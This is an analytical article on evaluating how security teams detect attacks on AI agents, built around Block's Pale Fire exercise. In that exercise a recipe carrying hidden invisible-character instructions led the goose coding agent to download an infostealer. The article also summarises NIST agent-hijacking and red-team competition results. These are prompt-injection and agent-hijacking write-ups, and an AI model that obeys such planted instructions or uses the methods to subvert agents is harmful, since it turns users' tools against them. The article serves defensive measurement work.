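### What Block changed

The other changes are easier to describe:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could put events on employees' calendars | External events appear only if the sender is known or the employee has interacted with the invitation |
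| Users couldn't easily see what a recipe contained | goose displays a recipe's instructions when it loads them |
| Recipes could contain invisible text | goose removes the invisible characters |
| Nothing looked for prompt injection | Block added detectors, and merged an early version into goose |
| The agent could run almost any command | According to ZenML, Block limited the permitted commands and built a detector for malicious ones |

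Most of these changes prevent attacks, but the calendar policy can also help detect them. ZenML describes it as requiring outsiders to send an email first, and Block's mail filters can scan that email for hidden text before the event reaches a calendar.

Open-source prompt injection detectors produced so many false alarms that analysts risked ignoring them. According to ZenML, Block got better results from a classifier it had built itself, followed by a language model that examines possible injections more closely. Even so, the speaker acknowledged that the team was struggling to reach acceptable rates of true and false positives, and Block has not published either rate.

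A purple-team exercise after the operation found a simpler signal. The invisible characters used to hide the text showed up in logs as unusual characters, but detecting them would have required a specific rule. Such a rule should be easy to add, although it would catch only this way of hiding text and would miss a malicious instruction in plain view.

Block doesn't report repeating the attack after these repairs, so there is no published evidence that they stop it or make it easier to detect. Later versions of goose added more protections. changelogs-info's *Goose Changelog* lists a security scan for recipes in version 1.15.0. Version 1.25.0 introduced a sandbox for Mac computers that can limit which folders the agent reads and writes and track the web addresses it visits (goose, 2026). The record of addresses could help an analyst connect the agent to events on the laptop. Neither release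 has any stated link to Pale Fire.

Attackers may still be able to exploit recipes. In a single unconfirmed report from September 2026, the security feed CraftedSignal (2026) described a flaw in goose version 1.37.0 that could let a recipe run commands without proper checks. It advised organisations to watch for unexpected programs and suspicious commands started by goose, which is the kind of link between agent and host that Block found inadequate.

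### Scoring the exercise

Block never set itself the time limits in the earlier scorecard for a coding agent, and it published no times to compare with them. The scorecard's rows are still useful as a list of questions.

| Criterion | Evidence from Pale Fire | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The infostealer's behaviour left a record, but Block gives no list for the other steps | Cannot be scored |
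| First correct alert | An alert fired, but perhaps only after the theft began | Cannot be scored |
| Triage | Analysts recognised that the activity needed action | At least partial |
| Escalation | Someone decided to isolate the environment | At least partial |
| Containment | DART isolated the environment, but perhaps after data had left | Cannot be scored |
| False alarms | No figures | Cannot be scored |
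| Reconstruction | Defenders traced the whole sequence, but with the red team's help | Cannot be scored |

Only two of the seven rows get a score, and even the score for escalation depends on whether DART isolated the environment before or after the red team confirmed that it was behind the activity. Isolating it beforehand would have required a real decision with incomplete evidence, which is much harder than doing so after the confirmation. The confirmation may also have ended the test early, since neither account describes DART revoking the developer's credentials, checking other laptops or drafting a notice.

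Containment is the most important row. The payload imitated data theft, so the result depends largely on whether any data reached the red team's server before DART cut the laptop off, which Block doesn't report. Infostealers usually send off what they collect soon after they start, so isolating a laptop within ten minutes, though quick by most standards, might still be too late to prevent the theft.

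The five-level scale for individual steps doesn't help much either. The successful attack can be divided into five steps: the agent reads the recipe, it calls its command tool, the command downloads the infostealer, the infostealer runs, and the stolen data leaves. Running the infostealer reaches level 4, because DART acted on the alert. Reading the recipe probably reaches level 1, because the hidden text left a record that no rule picked up. The levels of the other three steps are unknown, so between one and four of the five steps raised an alert, and alert coverage was between 20% and 80%.

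Five timestamps would have settled much of this: when the agent ran the command, when the alert fired, when an analyst judged it real, when the laptop lost its connection, and when any data arrived at the server. The red team's server and Block's own tools would normally record most of them. With those times, a reader could score the alert, triage and containment, and work out how much time DART had to spare. The remaining rows would need a list of the traces each step left and a count of false alarms on ordinary days.

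### What an assumed breach would have added

The red team spent most of the operation trying to get its payload to run. An assumed breach would have removed that obstacle. After the calendar campaign had failed for five days, the control team could have told ten employees about the exercise and asked them to run the poisoned recipe on their ordinary work laptops, two employees a day for a working week. The first day's runs would have exposed the typing error, and a corrected version could have run that afternoon.

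Ten runs would have given Block up to ten measurements each of time to detect and time to contain. They could also have covered different attacks, with five laptops running the infostealer and goose on the other five sharing a planted document through an approved extension. If DART had caught all five infostealers and none of the shared documents, Block would have learned far more about its ability to detect a manipulated agent than it did from one infostealer.

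DART would have been on alert after the first detection, so its later response times would have been faster than in a surprise attack. The runs would still have shown which steps left a record and which rules fired.

An assumed breach would also have skipped Block's original question of how an attacker could use goose to get in. The failed campaigns helped answer it by showing that outsiders could reach employees' calendars, that employees would join a call with strangers and run what they were told to, and that changes of model could defeat a carefully prepared attack. The operation could have served both purposes if the control team had set a deadline for the calendar campaign, then moved on to the ten laptops.

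### Other published exercises

Other published tests resemble Pale Fire but lack either an AI agent under attack or human defenders. Sophos describes a penetration test in which an AI agent was the attacker. Sophos staff made no attempt at stealth, and the agent set off many detections and alerts in the company's monitoring. The test is useful evidence about AI attackers that don't try to hide, but the company was not testing whether it could detect an attack on an agent.

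Belio, an engineer at Red Hat, tested automatic controls around AI agents and, unlike Block, reported what the controls missed (2026). A filter for prompt injection cut one kind of attack from 56% to zero but missed every attack of another kind, in which the request looked legitimate. None of the controls dealt with an agent writing an attacker's text into its own memory, because this looks identical to normal behaviour. These results would help an organisation decide which steps to include in an exercise, but the tests didn't cover analysts, who would have to judge the alerts and stop the agent.

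Public competitions are larger but have a different purpose. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which participants attacked 50 agents built on models from 10 leading developers. The agents included sales, finance and email assistants, and the aim was to find out how easily they could be broken.

Pale Fire therefore appears to be the only published exercise in which a red team attacked a company's working AI agent and the company reported how its human defenders responded. Conference talks or little-read reports may describe others, and companies probably run many that they never publish.

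Companies have good reason to be careful about what they publish, because a list of missed steps shows attackers where the monitoring is weak. Response times are less sensitive, especially once the company has repaired the faults. A company could publish when the first alert fired, when containment took effect and how many steps left a record, without describing any of its detection rules.

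## How far the results can be trusted

Block's defenders caught the only payload that ran in Operation Pale Fire. This shows that they can catch a payload of that kind, but not how often they would. An organisation that relies on its security operations centre needs to know that rate, and measuring it takes more runs than most exercises include.

### What a small number of runs supports

Suppose the defenders detect the attack in the only run of an exercise. If their true detection rate were just 5%, they would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of this result. At the usual 95% standard of confidence, one success therefore rules out only rates below 5%. When the defenders detect the attack in all of n runs, the lowest rate compatible with the result is:

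lowest rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all detected | Detection rate is at least | Miss rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

Defenders who catch every attack in 20 runs could still miss up to about one attack in seven. To show that they miss fewer than 5% of attacks, they need 59 runs without a miss, or 93 runs with one miss.

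When the defenders miss some of the attacks, a range is more useful than a lower limit. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For a detection rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Seventeen detections in 20 runs give a detection rate of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. A manager who is told "85%" should therefore allow for a true miss rate anywhere from about one in three to one in twenty.

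The more familiar textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give 69% to 101%. For 20 out of 20, it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the defenders could never miss. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations of AI models. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

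Small exercises can still answer some questions. If the defenders catch all five attacks of one kind and none of the five of another, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If both kinds were equally easy to catch, this split would occur in only one of every 252 exercises in which the defenders caught five of the ten attacks. A single miss can also be enough to act on. If step 1 of the attack on the coding agent left no record because the application discards documents, the company knows the cause and doesn't need 19 more runs to confirm it.

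### Why repeats are not new attacks

These calculations assume that each run is an independent sample of the attacks the organisation wants to catch, but 20 runs with the same poisoned document are not independent samples. If the company's rule flags connections to new outside addresses, it may catch all 20 but miss every attack that sends the data through an approved service. The 14% limit on the miss rate therefore applies only to the scenario that the red team repeated.

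NIST's *New Report* similarly distinguishes an AI model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain because they depend on which questions were chosen for the set. The underlying publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one example, models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, but on one set their results were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions.

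Two security operations centres (SOCs) could both detect 83% of attacks but need different fixes. If the first catches each of six scenarios about five times in six, it needs to make its existing defences more reliable. If the second always catches five of the scenarios and never the sixth, it needs a new detection rule, because an attacker who finds the sixth will go undetected every time.

A standard formula estimates how many independent runs a set of repeats is worth:

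effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ (from 0 to 1) measures how similar the results within a scenario are. With four scenarios, five runs each and a ρ of 0.8, the 20 runs give about as much information as five independent runs. The company would have to estimate ρ, and four scenarios are too few to do that well. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small, grouped samples, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping gave reliable intervals. Reporting the result for each scenario separately is simpler and harder to misread.

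NIST's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 provides evidence from attempts to hijack AI agents that repeated attacks behave differently from new ones. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have worked. The 80% figure suggests that attacks failed nearly every time in some cases and worked immediately in others.

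An AI attacker varies its attacks more than a script does. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four older models each attacked the same deliberately weak server 100 times. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in its 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. But all of them attacked the same three services, so even 98 strategies were a narrow sample of what a company might face.

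Red teams can't draw a random sample of future attacks because nobody has a complete list of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is an estimate tied to a particular threat model, including which goals attackers pursue and how often. Detection rates have the same limitation. More runs also don't make different measures comparable. If one company counts only alerts raised within 15 minutes and another counts any alert that day, their rates measure different things, much as two-year survival under one medical treatment differs from three-year survival under another.

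### The model, the detector and the people

Results also vary because the model may not follow the injected instruction, the detector may miss the attack, and the people responding may be busy or absent. An exercise that doesn't measure these three factors separately can produce an overall rate without showing what to repair.

Attack results can vary widely between runs of the same model. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their users, includes three runs of one small model with different random seeds. The model obeyed injected instructions in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases, while its main score barely changed, at 30%, 30% and 29%. Attack results can therefore be unstable even when the overall score is stable.

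A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same record, but a language model used as a detector may not. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), models that judge whether a jailbreak worked can reach different verdicts on different runs. The paper proposes counting a success only when every repeated judgement agrees. To measure this variation in its own detector, a company can store the records of one attack and submit them 20 times. If the detector flags only 14 of the 20 submissions, differences in the attack can't explain the mixed results, because the records were identical each time.

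How people respond to an alert varies with the shift, the workload and the day. Ten runs on Tuesday afternoons may show only how one analyst performs on a quiet shift. The control team can instead send comparable prepared alerts to several shifts over a few weeks, changing the details so that nobody recognises them. Some should arrive during a busy handover or when the usual expert is on leave.

A tester studying people's responses has to keep the model's behavior as consistent as possible. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people react to manipulated AI agents, tested nine attack scenarios ten times each on six models before involving participants. The study then used GPT-4o, on which the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so that nearly every participant would encounter the manipulation. An assumed breach serves the same purpose in a SOC exercise.

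### Why a failed attack is not a detection

Suppose the red team sends 40 poisoned documents to the coding agent. The agent follows the instructions in 24, and the defenders' systems raise a correct alert on 18 of those. The company then switches to a more resistant model and repeats the exercise with the same detection rules.

| | First model | More resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 40 |
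| Agent followed the instructions | 24 | 4 |
| Correct alerts on those attacks | 18 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| 95% interval | 55% to 88% | 30% to 95% |
| "Failed or detected" | 34 of 40 (85%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |

The last row improves by 13 percentage points although detection hasn't improved. The company is safer against these documents, and it should report that as better prevention. But an attacker who finds wording that works on the new model will face the same detection rules as before. The new model also makes those rules harder to assess, because only four attacks got far enough to test them. Ten or twenty assumed-breach runs would narrow the interval.

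An alert about a failed attempt is a real detection and may give the SOC an early warning. Such alerts should be reported separately, as a share of all failed attempts.

Testers can also mistake a technical fault for a defence. In Erdem's experiment, 39 of Claude Sonnet 4's 100 runs ended early because the provider's service was overloaded. An earlier draft had recorded these errors as safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%, but the full logs showed that the model had not refused. The control team should therefore record whether each attack stopped because the agent ignored the instruction, a technical control blocked it, the defenders intervened, or something broke. Only the defenders' intervention is evidence of a working response. A blocked attack counts as detected only if the block also produced an alert.

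### Attackers who adapt and defenders who tune

Critics of scripted exercises point out that a real attacker who meets an obstacle will try something else. NIST's hijacking tests show how much this can matter. NIST staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace for development and the rest for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

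A later competition supports the same conclusion. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Both studies measured whether attacks worked, not whether a SOC noticed them, so they don't show how far detection would fall against an adaptive attacker, though it probably would fall.

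A scripted attack is still useful as a minimum standard. Defenders who miss it are unlikely to do better against someone who adapts, and because the steps stay the same, the company can compare one exercise with the next. The red team can then spend a few more days adapting its attack, using only what a real attacker could learn, such as the fact that a connection has dropped, and not what it can read on the SOC's screens. In the competition, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a team whose company uses several models could save time by starting with the most resistant.

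Defenders can also adapt to the test. After an exercise, an analyst may write a rule that recognises the red team's file name or server, and the SOC will then pass the same test without being much better prepared for a real attack. AI detectors have a related problem with the data used to build them. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which simple methods matched or beat leading detectors on unfamiliar data.

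The exercise is meant to lead to some tuning of detection rules, but catching the same attack on a repeat doesn't show how the SOC would handle other attacks. To test that, the red team needs to use variants that the rule's author has never seen.

### Staff who suspect an exercise

Analysts may guess that an attack is a test, perhaps because it comes just before an audit or a planted file looks too convenient. They may then respond faster than usual, or more slowly because they have stopped worrying. Secrecy reduces this problem but can't remove it, since the control team doesn't know whether the analysts suspect a test.

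Part of the result is unaffected if analysts suspect a test, because they can't create a record that the application never kept or make an automatic rule fire earlier. For the human steps, the control team can compare response times in the exercise with those for ordinary tickets. If analysts normally take 40 minutes to open a medium-severity alert but opened the exercise's alert in four, the company should plan on 40. The control team can also ask the analysts afterwards when they first suspected a test, and report response times before and after that point separately.

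Short tests on unpredictable days would help too. If staff know a test could come at any time, they have less reason to behave differently during any one exercise.

### Results that go out of date

An AI deployment can change without anyone at the company editing its code. Zhang and colleagues list causes of this drift, including a refreshed document index, an altered system prompt and a supplier's update to a model or tool. After any of these changes, a rule that flags commands unusual for the coding agent might miss the attack or trigger constantly.

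Parts of a result can go out of date separately. A new model may make last month's prompt-injection figures useless, and a reorganisation of the SOC may change who can revoke a credential on a Sunday, but neither change affects the other finding. The company should therefore store each result with its date and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and detection rules. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking fingerprints of outside models and tools, which would also help the company notice when a supplier has changed one.

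### Can continuous monitoring replace exercises?

Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on red teams. They say operators should treat attacks and failures as normal conditions of running an AI application, because no amount of testing or training will make a model perfect. They call red teaming "episodic and anticipatory" because it happens at intervals and covers only the threats and attacker behaviour that its designers imagined. They therefore expect it to lag behind new attacks that emerge while the system is running. They also consider guardrails insufficient, since a filter that examines one input or action can't detect an attack spread over several stages.

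Their alternative is to monitor the whole application continuously. They divide its work into eight stages, from the user's request to the delivered answer, and list the signs to watch for in 14 categories of threat. Staff or automated systems would then rank the alerts, trace each incident to its cause and contain it. They accept that red teaming is necessary and want monitoring to complement it.

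They are right that an exercise can't protect a system between tests. But their monitoring also depends on which threats people imagine, because someone has to choose the 14 categories and the signs of each. The paper acknowledges that legitimate instructions can look exactly like malicious ones, and it calls for defenders to keep adding suspicious patterns in a process "akin to continuous red-teaming". It gives no detection rates for the proposed scheme.

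A security operations center can count its alerts and work out how many were false, but monitoring alone can't show how many attacks raised no alert. A day without alerts looks the same whether nobody attacked or a software update renamed a log field and silently disabled a rule. To tell the two apart, someone has to carry out a known attack and check whether it raises an alert. Outside evaluators now also test developers' monitoring of their own AI agents.

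Monitoring and red teaming can make up for each other's weaknesses. Odd events found by monitoring can suggest scenarios that the red team would not have imagined. Small automatic tests can fill the gaps between red-team exercises. For the coding agent, the company could have a test account read a planted credential every day and check that the alert arrives within five minutes. If the alert rule breaks, the company will learn of it within a day instead of at the next annual exercise. The daily test covers only one known action. It also shouldn't reach the analysts as a real alert every time, or they will learn to ignore it.

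### Retesting after repairs and changes

After a repair, the red team should first replay the steps that the defenders missed, using the same variants. Replaying the steps shows whether the repair works, and reusing the variants makes small samples more informative. Suppose the SOC detected 12 of 20 variants before a repair and 17 of 20 afterwards. If the two sets were different but equally difficult, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 8% of the time. If they were the same 20 variants, and the SOC newly caught five without losing any, the figure would be about 3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend paired comparisons because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

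The red team should also hold back some variants from the start. It could write 30, share 20 chosen at random with the defenders during the repairs, and keep the other ten secret. Choosing at random prevents the red team from saving its hardest attacks for the end. Suppose the SOC then catches 19 of the 20 shared variants but only five of the ten secret ones. If the two groups were equally easy to detect, chance would produce a gap this large in that direction less than 1% of the time, so the new rules probably fit the shared examples too closely. The SOC's estimated detection rate on unseen variants of this attack is 50%, with an interval of about 24% to 76%.

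NIST's programme for evaluating AI models, announced in July 2026, uses the same safeguard. It keeps its test data away from developers so that the data can't end up in a model's training, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A SOC's secret variants can't be reused for as long, because the red team has to write new ones once the defenders have investigated them.

Srivastava and colleagues say that red teaming should be cyclical, especially when an application's structure changes. A company can't run a complete exercise after every update, but it can decide in advance which part each event should trigger:

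| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model or system prompt | Prompt injection, the agent's tool calls and the alerts they should raise |
| A new tool, permission or data source | Every attack path that the change makes possible |
| A change to logs or detection rules | Whether each expected record arrives and each alert fires |
| New SOC staff, a new contractor or new on-call rules | An unannounced, timed response |
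| A real incident or a newly published attack | A scenario based on it |
| A year without a complete exercise | The whole path, with some unseen variants |

When the company changes its detection rules, it can test them by replaying stored records of earlier attacks through its detection software, which takes little effort and can run automatically. When it deploys a new model, the red team has to run the attack again, because the old records contain the previous model's tool calls and the new model may carry out the same hidden instruction with different commands.
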